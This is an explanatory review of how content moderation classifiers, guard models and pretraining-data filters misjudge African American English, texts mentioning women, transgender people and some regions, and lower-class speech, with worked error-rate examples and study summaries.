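# Unequal accuracy of content moderation and detoxification models across dialects, cultures, religions and social classes

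## What moderation and detoxification systems do, and how their errors are counted

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Platforms receive far more posts than people could read, so software makes many of the first decisions. This software flags harmless posts from some groups more often than those from others (over-flagging) and misses more of the abuse that some groups face (under-protection). Detoxification is a related family of methods meant to make language models write less abusive text, but it can also make a model worse at handling the way some communities write.

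*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes platforms that combine automated detection with user reports and reviewers in lower-wage countries who work for contractors. A typical reviewer handles hundreds of items a day and has seconds for each.

### From word lists to written policies

The oldest tool is the word list, which blocks any post containing a banned term. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) compares it to "find and replace". Users can get round it by changing a letter. A word list also can't distinguish an insult from a quotation of that insult, or from a reclaimed slur, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in solidarity or pride.

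Toxicity classifiers replaced the list with a score. Developers train a model on posts that people have labelled, and the model then rates new posts for how rude, abusive or hateful they are. The best-known is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service covers 18 languages and has separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 research papers that used or studied it.

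It is hard to say what a Perspective score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the probability of. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the comment is very severe. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

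Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company stopped taking usage requests after February 2026 and will not help users migrate. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Much of the evidence on unequal accuracy concerns Perspective, and nobody will be able to rerun those tests on the live service once it closes. Some checking will remain possible because Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets.

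The successors are mostly language models. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a text breaks a written safety policy. Many guard models protect chatbots. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes classifiers that check a user's prompt, or the chatbot's answer, before or after the answer appears. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) documents considerable differences in what guard models return. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a text safe or unsafe and names one of 14 hazard categories. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no answers and no category. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation returns a score for each category. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the text and computes the probability that the answer to "does this violate the policy?" is yes.

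That last design changes who can alter the rules and how quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier does not take the policy as input. It learns to roughly approximate the rule that labellers applied, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. A policy-reading model takes both the policy and the post as input, so a moderator can change the rule by editing a document. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a custom policy in this way and can give its verdict with or without written reasoning. General-purpose language models can do the same job without special training, and Meta has begun testing tools built on them, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

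Training a model for safety does not always make it better at moderation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the policy of the social network Bluesky and 1,000 random posts from it. They measured performance with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system catches most harmful posts and most of its flags are correct. A version of Llama Guard, a model trained for safety, scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44.

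A written policy also doesn't settle every case. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, which communities work out through deliberation and appeals. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning over a policy is too slow and expensive to apply to everything, and in some domains it uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the larger model reviews. If those classifiers miss abuse in a particular dialect, the larger model won't review it.

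### Detoxifying a language model

Moderation acts on what people post, while detoxification acts on the text a model generates. Developers can try to detoxify a model by removing toxic text from the training corpus, training the finished model further on inoffensive text, steering word selection during generation, or screening the output with a classifier. Detoxification can also mean using a model to rewrite a toxic sentence as a neutral one.

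Moderation and detoxification share tools. Google and DeepMind have both reported scoring training text with Perspective and removing what it flagged. Other researchers used Perspective both to label their training data and to evaluate the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a model that has learned Perspective's mistakes scores well on a test that contains the same mistakes.

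When a platform wrongly removes a post, its author may notice and appeal, but no author finds out when a developer wrongly discards a community's writing from a training corpus. The damage appears later, when a model trained on that corpus handles the community's language badly.

### Dialect, register and African American English

Linguists use the word "variety" for any language or any recognisable way of using a language. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) distinguishes dialect, which depends on the speakers' social background, from register, which depends on the situation, and from period, which depends on when the language is used. A preacher, for example, uses one register in a sermon and another when texting a brother.

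Software can misjudge register as well as dialect. The documentation of Discourse, a program for running online forums, warns that friendly swearing easily crosses the threshold of Perspective's standard model. This error of register can affect speakers of any dialect. A study that took one group's posts from banter and another's from news comments would confuse the effects of register and dialect.

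Researchers in this field have studied African American English (AAE) more than any other dialect. AAE is a family of varieties spoken mainly by Black Americans, and linguists also call it African American Vernacular English or African American Language. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, set off a national argument by deciding to recognise AAE and take it into account in teaching Standard English. In response, the Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". For instance, the bare *be* in "she be working" marks a habit, so the sentence means that she works regularly, whether or not she is working now.

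African American English (AAE) has consistent grammar and spelling, so a classifier can learn to associate those features with the label "toxic" if the training data contain that association.

### Where a community can lose out

Errors can start with how the training text is collected. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites data in which harmful posts made up no more than about 3% of tweets. At that rate, a random sample would give labellers very little abuse to work with, so researchers search for slurs and heated topics instead. In the resulting dataset, those words appear mostly in abusive posts, and a model trained on it can learn to treat the words themselves as abusive. This harms people whose ordinary conversation includes reclaimed slurs, or identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim".

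Policy staff then write labelling guidelines, and annotators apply them to thousands of posts. If the annotators misread a dialect, their misreading becomes the correct answer in the model's training data. The guidelines can also be at fault. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions to annotators accepted either one. Jigsaw published no account of who the annotators were, so outsiders can measure a disparity in Perspective's scores but, as Hartmann and colleagues stress, cannot trace it to the annotators, the instructions or the texts.

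Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total error over all examples. If a group supplies few of those examples, the model can do badly on that group's posts while barely raising the total error.

Somebody must then choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a post. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* gives a default of 0.8 for its commenting software, while researchers have often used 0.7. A single threshold treats all writers equally only if equal scores mean equal harm. If harmless posts in one dialect tend to score higher than harmless posts in another, more of them are wrongly flagged. For a model that works from a written policy, the policy's wording partly determines how readily it flags posts. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to bare category definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

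The consequences of a flag depend on how a platform uses the model. Coral's software warns commenters that their words may be toxic and lets them rewrite the comment. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a human moderator. Another platform might delete the same comment immediately.

### Counting the errors

Every decision to flag or pass a post can be right or wrong, which gives four simple measures:

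- False-positive rate = harmless posts flagged ÷ all harmless posts
- Miss rate = harmful posts passed ÷ all harmful posts
- Precision = harmful posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged
- Accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions

The false-positive rate measures over-flagging and the miss rate measures under-protection. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate.

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. The same system moderates 1,000 posts from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 50 of each group's posts are harmful.

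| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 19 of 950 | 57 of 950 |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Precision | 68% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 92.3% |

A harmless post from group B is three times as likely to be flagged, and a harmful one is twice as likely to get through. Accuracy barely reflects this difference, because most posts are harmless and most decisions are easy. A system that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate in both groups, which is higher than the real system's accuracy in group B. Pooling the groups hides most of the accuracy gap. If group B writes 5% of all posts, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97.1% + 0.05 × 92.3%, or about 96.9%.

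No change of threshold would put this right. Raising it for group B would reduce the false positives but let more harmful posts through, and lowering it would do the reverse. At any threshold strict enough to bring B's false-positive rate down to 2%, its miss rate would be at least the present 40%, double A's. The scores themselves separate harmful from harmless posts less well in B. (AUC, a measure that does not depend on any one threshold, captures that kind of weakness.)

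The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators had mislabeled 30 of group B's 57 wrongly flagged posts as harmful, the same moderation decisions would appear to catch 60 of 80 harmful posts and wrongly flag 27 of 920 harmless ones. The miss rate would be 25% and the false-positive rate 2.9%, so group B would look almost as well served as group A.

Real figures are often more lopsided than the invented ones. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of their random Bluesky posts unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so all its flags were correct but it missed 88% of the unsafe posts. The best general model, Gemini 3.5, missed a third of them. Its precision was 0.55, which means it wrongly flagged only about 15 of the 973 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5%. When harm is rare, even a low false-positive rate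 makes a large share of the flags wrong.

The same study shows how hard it is to compare communities using random posts. A sample of 1,000 contained about 27 unsafe posts, and dividing those by dialect would leave only a few per group. None of the systems flagged any of another 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies, but this is reassuring mainly for people who write in a similarly formal style.

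Detoxified models need a different measure, because the worry is partly about what they can no longer model. Perplexity expresses how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20. A higher value means that the model fits the text less well. Perplexity can differ between two varieties of English simply because the sample texts differ in subject or length, so it is more informative to compare how much detoxification raises perplexity on AAE with how much it does on other English.

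### When a gap in error rates is a harm

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that many never explained why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. They asked researchers to state who is harmed, how and why. They also used an existing distinction between allocational harms, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, and representational harms, in which it demeans a group or fails to recognise it. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them.

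Blodgett and colleagues set out three possible consequences of inflated toxicity scores for AAE. The scores may contribute to a low opinion of the dialect. Platforms may remove more of its speakers' posts, leaving them less room to take part. Speakers may also have to change how they write to avoid both. Statistics on removed posts would miss this third harm, because a commenter who sees Coral's warning and rewrites a harmless sentence in standard English has had no post removed. A classifier that rates AAE grammar as offensive also adds to a long-standing negative judgement of the dialect. Its speakers already face penalties in schools, in the search for housing and in courtrooms, where listeners misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony.

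Those consequences fall on authors, whereas missed posts harm the people they attack, who may belong to a different group. The invented table sorts posts by author, so it cannot show who was harmed by the 20 harmful posts that the system passed in group B. Those posts may have attacked other members of B, in slang that the classifier handled badly, or they may have attacked outsiders. Measuring under-protection therefore requires sorting harmful posts by target as well as by author.

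## Studies of training text: whose writing is scarce or filtered out

Most language models, including those that moderate posts, first train on a very large collection of web text called a pretraining corpus. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard much of it, including duplicates, menus, spam, pornography and pages in the wrong language. When they publish the discarded pages, or at least the filter, outsiders can check whose writing was removed.

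### The word list behind C4

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published an early study of this kind, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. It examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and used to train the language model T5. The Google researchers kept only pages that a language detector rated as English with a probability of at least 0.99. They also removed every page that contained any entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's compilers had wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, a much narrower task than selecting a model's training text.

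The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%. Those pages held 21% of the text, so they were longer than average, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

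They then measured how strongly 22 patterns for identity terms were associated with removal, using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual", had the strongest association, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. This measure ranks the terms but does not give the share of pages removed for each. In a random sample of 50 removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of this small sample did contain the kind of material the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

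The dialect analysis used a statistical model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how likely a text is to belong to African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, white-aligned English or a remaining category. The word list removed 42% of the pages that the model classified as AAE and 32% of Hispanic-aligned pages, compared with 6.2% of white-aligned pages. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were white-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

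Some writing was scarce even before word-list filtering. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 of C4's pages were hosted, and 51.3% were in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were about 340 hosted in India and 3 in Nigeria, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is only a rough guide to authorship, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

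Dodge and colleagues recommend giving up word lists for this purpose altogether. A less drastic option is to read what a list removes and correct its errors. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, reports that the developers' bad-word list matched parts of harmless words such as *zabūn* ("customer") after they expanded it with the particles that attach to Arabic words. Correcting the list recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents it had removed.

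Language detectors can also filter out dialects, even without a list of bad words, by treating them as poor examples of the standard language. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) notes that its filter might score Dutch dialects as "less Dutch". Its developers read borderline examples and set the thresholds separately for each source.

### How a quality filter learns its preferences

A word list can at least be printed out and argued over. The preferences of a quality filter are harder to see, because they lie in the weights of a trained classifier. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The procedure has four steps:

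1. Collect "high-quality" examples. The researchers took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.
2. Collect "low-quality" examples, in this case 240 million words drawn at random from Common Crawl.
3. Break each document into words and short sequences of words, and fit a logistic regression that separates the two sets. The regression gives each sequence a weight wᵢ and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

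   P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)))

Here xᵢ measures how much of sequence i the document contains, and b is a constant. The fitted formula then gives each new page a score, and pages with high scores are favoured.

This procedure labels a document "high-quality" if it came from Wikipedia, a book or a popular Reddit link, without anyone judging its quality. Any word that is more common in those sources than on the web at large gets a positive weight, whether the reason is subject, formality or spelling. A well-written page about a village fair counts as a low-quality example if the random sample includes it.

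The good examples also come from a narrow range of sources. In OpenWebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, led by the BBC and the *Guardian*. Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas. The rebuilt filter separated these sources from everything else with 91.7% accuracy. Such a filter will give lower scores to writing that differs from that of journalists and encyclopedists.

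To find out which people, Gururangan and colleagues needed writing of one genre from many kinds of places. They collected 910,000 articles that appeared between 2010 and 2019 in the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and matched 968 of the schools to official data on the school and its surroundings. With the other factors held constant, each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average quality score:

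- a county population 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of local home values
- four times as many students

These effects are modest, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. They also describe places rather than individual families, since nobody recorded the income of any student's family.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The main regression on schools did not adjust for topic or length, so some of the advantage of wealthy, urban schools may come from the topics and length of their newspapers'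 articles. If so, dialect bias could explain less of the gap, but rural students' writing scores lower either way.

The filter is hard to defend as a measure of quality, because its scores agreed poorly with other measures in every comparison Gururangan and colleagues tried. It gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. Its scores for 12,100 English-proficiency essays had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the candidate had answered. It scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

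*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer filters in which a language model grades each page against a written definition of quality. This makes the criterion visible, but the model may still give lower grades to text in a dialect that was rare in its training data.

### African American English in open corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested both generations of filter and found very little AAE left in 12 openly available corpora. The 2016 dialect model labelled the highest share of documents as AAE, 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection that developers are meant to filter further. The share was 0.12% in Dolma, 0.07% in C4 and 0.007% in the first RedPajama. It was about 0.03% in FineWeb, but 0.0009%, or roughly one document in 110,000, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier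 rates as educational.

Deas and colleagues compare these shares with the make-up of the US population, which is too high a benchmark because AAE speakers also write a great deal in standard English. The differences between corpora are more informative, because they vary with how strictly each corpus was filtered.

The dialect labels are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English (AAE) with training in linguistics or language technology to examine 1,054 texts, mostly ones from C4 that the dialect model had labelled AAE. The speakers found AAE features in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The model was trained on tweets, and it apparently mislabelled text about hip-hop on web pages as AAE.

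Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 pages in African American English (AAE) in C4 before the word list was applied and 280,604 afterward, a loss of 37%. This is close to the well-known figure of 42% from Dodge and colleagues, but both teams used the same dialect model, so the two results are not independent. Both figures are also weakened because some of the lost pages must have been lyrics and keyword lists, which are likely to contain swearing whoever wrote them. The word list surely removes AAE at a higher rate than other English, because it includes a reclaimed slur that is common among Black speakers, but how much higher the rate is for ordinary writing by AAE speakers is unknown.

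The pages that do contain AAE features are an unrepresentative sample of the dialect. The native speakers judged 51% of such texts in the filtered C4 unlikely to come from an AAE speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and others were posts from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE shared eight-token strings with published hip-hop lyrics.

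The speakers also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to generate. These percentages are weak evidence because the speakers hardly agreed on which texts fit either description. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was −0.02 for stereotypes and 0.19 for appropriateness.

Filtering also changes which grammatical features of AAE remain in the data. The missing *be* of "he running" was the most frequent AAE feature in C4 before the word-list filter was applied, but was much less prominent afterwards. Because AAE differs by region and class, Deas and colleagues suggest that filtering removes more of some speakers' language than others'.

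Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. Half were pages that the dialect model rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and half were pages it rated as white mainstream English. The researchers converted every filter's output to a common scale and compared the averages. Thirteen filters, including language detectors and toxicity classifiers, scored the AAE pages lower. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their standard for good writing, which is unexpected given the findings on school newspapers.

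Thirteen out of 16 is a striking count, but there are three reasons for caution:

- An average score is not a removal rate, which depends on the threshold a developer picks.
- The AAE pages were about a third shorter than the others, and Gururangan and colleagues had found that length alone raises a quality score.
- In C4, pages rated at least 80% likely to be AAE were the ones that native speakers confirmed least often. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAE" pages in the test were keyword lists, and a low score for a keyword list is no injustice to a dialect.

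A second experiment used texts of known origin but had no comparison group of mainstream English. Eleven of the filters rated transcripts of recorded AAE conversation more highly than both AAE tweets and hip-hop lyrics. However, few such transcripts are online, so they rarely reach a filter. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. If so, a developer who wanted to fix the shortage would have to seek out AAE writing, with its speakers' consent, because loosening a threshold would mostly let in more lyrics and advertising.

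### Filters and the people a text mentions

Dialect studies try to identify who wrote a page, which is harder than identifying whom it is about. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl. They used software to find every named person with an entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. That gave them a gender and an origin for about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions that disappeared. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

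| Share of mentions removed (%) | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
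| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Filters aimed at harmful content generally removed text about women more often than text about men, in some cases three or four times as often, though the difference was negligible with Perspective. Part of the gap is clearly due to pornography, which a developer may well want to exclude from the corpus. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor. The figures do not separate the removal of pornography from the loss of ordinary text about women.

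The quality filters removed far more text than the other filters, affected men more, and were ineffective against abuse. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models to learn what developers do, and found that disclosure had worsened over time. They found no mention of filtering for harmful content for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Unusually, the makers of the Dolma corpus tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Everything auditors know about filtering therefore comes from open corpora and rebuilt filters, and the companies behind the most widely used models may filter better or worse.

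A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), added three guard models to the comparison: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model. It ran these and four pretraining filters over Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The guard models received each sentence as if a user had typed it to a chatbot.

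| Share of sentences flagged (%) | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The differences between regions were even larger. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central America and 6.5% of those that mentioned Western Europe.

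Stranisci and colleagues computed these rates only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates are not the chances that a sentence about a transgender person or a Honduran gets flagged. Suppose that 10,000 sentences mention some group, that 100 of them contain a word from the list, and that a guard model flags 70 of those 100. The rate would be 70%, even if the guard model passed all the other 9,900.

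The Central American figure looks like a case of this. C4's word list, which is mainly sexual vocabulary, accounted for 99.3% of the Central American sentences in the set, so the guard models were mostly classifying sentences that contained sexual words. A few escort or pornography sites that repeat a nationality on every page could produce such a result. The audit shows that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, three guard models from different developers are harsher on those about women and transgender people, but it doesn't measure how often the models flag harmless mentions in general.

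The agreement results for the whole set of about 308,000 sentences are less exposed to this problem. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard are modern guard models that process whole sentences, yet their verdicts agreed moderately well with C4's old list of sexual words (kappa of about 0.5). Their verdicts agreed only weakly with the slur list and the two trained classifiers in the audit.

HateBase flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, because its slurs target other groups. It may therefore under-protect transgender people, since a list without the slurs used against them will miss abuse that contains those slurs.

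Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. These figures are not general error rates, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed and only two people judged them. The students' reasons were hard to turn into a rule. They wanted some advertisements for sex work removed because these objectified the workers, and others kept because removal would make the workers invisible.

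All these counts cover people mentioned in a text, who may not have helped write it. *AboutMe* (2024) comes closer to authorship by using website owners' descriptions of themselves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites it as evidence that quality filters systematically exclude communities and topics.

### Social class

No published study appears to report how a moderation system's rate of wrongly flagged or missed posts varies with the author's income, education or class. The closest evidence on social class comes from the school newspapers, and it is indirect because the data describe neighbourhoods rather than individual authors.

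Research on social class is scarce throughout language technology, not only in moderation. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in the field, and found only about 20 that dealt with socioeconomic status at all. One reason is that class is awkward to measure. Assessing it properly means asking about education, income, occupation and family, which many people find intrusive. Social media profiles seldom contain this information, and the people who do list an occupation tend to have a prestigious one.

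Researchers have had more success learning the backgrounds of the people who label posts, because they can ask them. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses a hate-speech dataset that records its annotators' education and a toxicity dataset that records its annotators' education and income.

In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) avoided the privacy problem by using fictional speakers. They gathered 95,000 utterances from 19 television series and films, including *The Wire*, *Downton Abbey* and *Trainspotting*. They coded each production by the class, race and region of its main characters because they could not reliably tell which character was speaking, so the earl and the kitchen maid in *Downton Abbey* share a label. They then measured how well existing software performed on the utterances.

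The clearest result was in speech recognition, where three systems transcribed the American shows with lower error rates when the casts were higher-class and whiter. A platform that moderates video using automatic transcripts would have less accurate text to check for some speakers, although the study did not test this.

Perplexity varied less consistently with class. Among American shows with Black casts, it averaged 329 for lower-class speech and 260 for middle- and upper-class speech, as expected. Among those with white casts, it averaged 275 for the lower class, 206 for the middle-to-upper group and 302 for the upper class, so upper-class speech was the hardest for the models to predict. The selection of shows may explain this. *Arrested Development* is the only American series coded as white and upper-class, and *Sex and the City* is the only one coded as white and middle-to-upper, so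 the effect of the characters' class can't be separated from that of the scriptwriters' style.

The researchers also ran four grammar-correction models, which altered lower-class speech more often, though the size of the corrections differed little between classes. Some changes destroyed the meaning. For example, a *Trainspotting* character's line that he is "off the skag" ("skag" is Scottish slang for heroin) became "off the grid". A moderation model that similarly misread slang could miss a drug reference or a threat, but *Classist Tools* did not test moderation.

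### From missing text to wrong decisions

A shortage of AAE in a pretraining corpus does not by itself determine the error rate of a moderation system built on it. Developers usually train such a system further on labelled posts, which may contain plenty of AAE, labelled well or badly. A model that saw little AAE in pretraining might flag the dialect's harmless grammar, miss its insults, or do neither after training on enough well-labelled examples. Removing abusive text from the corpus can also make models worse at recognising toxicity, as happened in an experiment cited by Stranisci and Hardmeier.

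Counting a classifier's false positives and false negatives requires posts whose correct labels are known. A corpus has no such labels, and other filters are a poor substitute because their outputs agree so little, so people have to read the posts and decide which ones are harmful.

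## Studies of annotators: who decides what counts as toxic

The labels treated as correct in a moderation dataset come from annotators, usually crowd workers paid a small fee per post. Several people read each post, and the majority's choice becomes the label. The best-known findings on dialect come from two Twitter datasets, one with at least three annotators per tweet and the other with five.

A majority vote amplifies the commonest view among the annotators. If a share p of them would call a tweet offensive, a panel of three will label it offensive with probability

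3p² − 2p³

Suppose nine in ten annotators misread a harmless phrase in African American English (AAE) as an insult. Panels of three, deciding by majority vote, would label it offensive 97% of the time, and the tenth annotator, perhaps the only one who speaks the dialect, would almost never affect the result. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict the panels' decisions because the labels are its only definition of harm.

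Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, and a negative value means people disagreed more than chance would predict. The correction for chance matters because most posts are harmless. Two people who each flagged a random 10% of posts would agree on 82% of them, yet their alpha would be 0.

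An alpha of 0.80 counts as high agreement between annotators, and toxicity labels rarely come close to it. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset and 0.24 for a dataset of safety ratings. Annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) agreed more when labeling tweets, with a kappa of 0.50 overall and between 0.36 and 0.65 depending on the language.

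### African American English and the label "offensive"

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for dialect bias in the two Twitter datasets published by Thomas Davidson's team in 2017 (24,783 tweets) and Antigoni-Maria Founta's team in 2018 (99,996 tweets). They used the 2016 dialect model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. That probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson's data and at 0.355 with "abusive" in Founta's.

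AAE was associated mainly with the labels for rudeness, not the label for outright hatred. Its correlation with the hatred label was slightly negative in Davidson's data and 0.14 in Founta's. The second figure fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing the form of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets it had not seen.

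| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson data: non-offensive tweets classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson data: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Founta data: non-abusive tweets classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta data: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

By accuracy alone, the first classifier would seem to serve AAE speakers better. Annotators labelled 77% of all tweets in Davidson's data "offensive", and AAE tweets more often than others, so a classifier that leaned towards that label was usually right about AAE tweets. The false positives, if anything, understate the problem, because they include only AAE tweets that the classifier flagged after the annotators had judged them inoffensive.

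The pattern also appeared in new tweets. The classifier trained on Davidson's data gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. To avoid relying on the dialect model, Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey. The averages were 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors. The smaller gap makes sense, since Black Americans do not always write in AAE. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that both comparisons assume tweets are, on average, equally toxic in the two groups.

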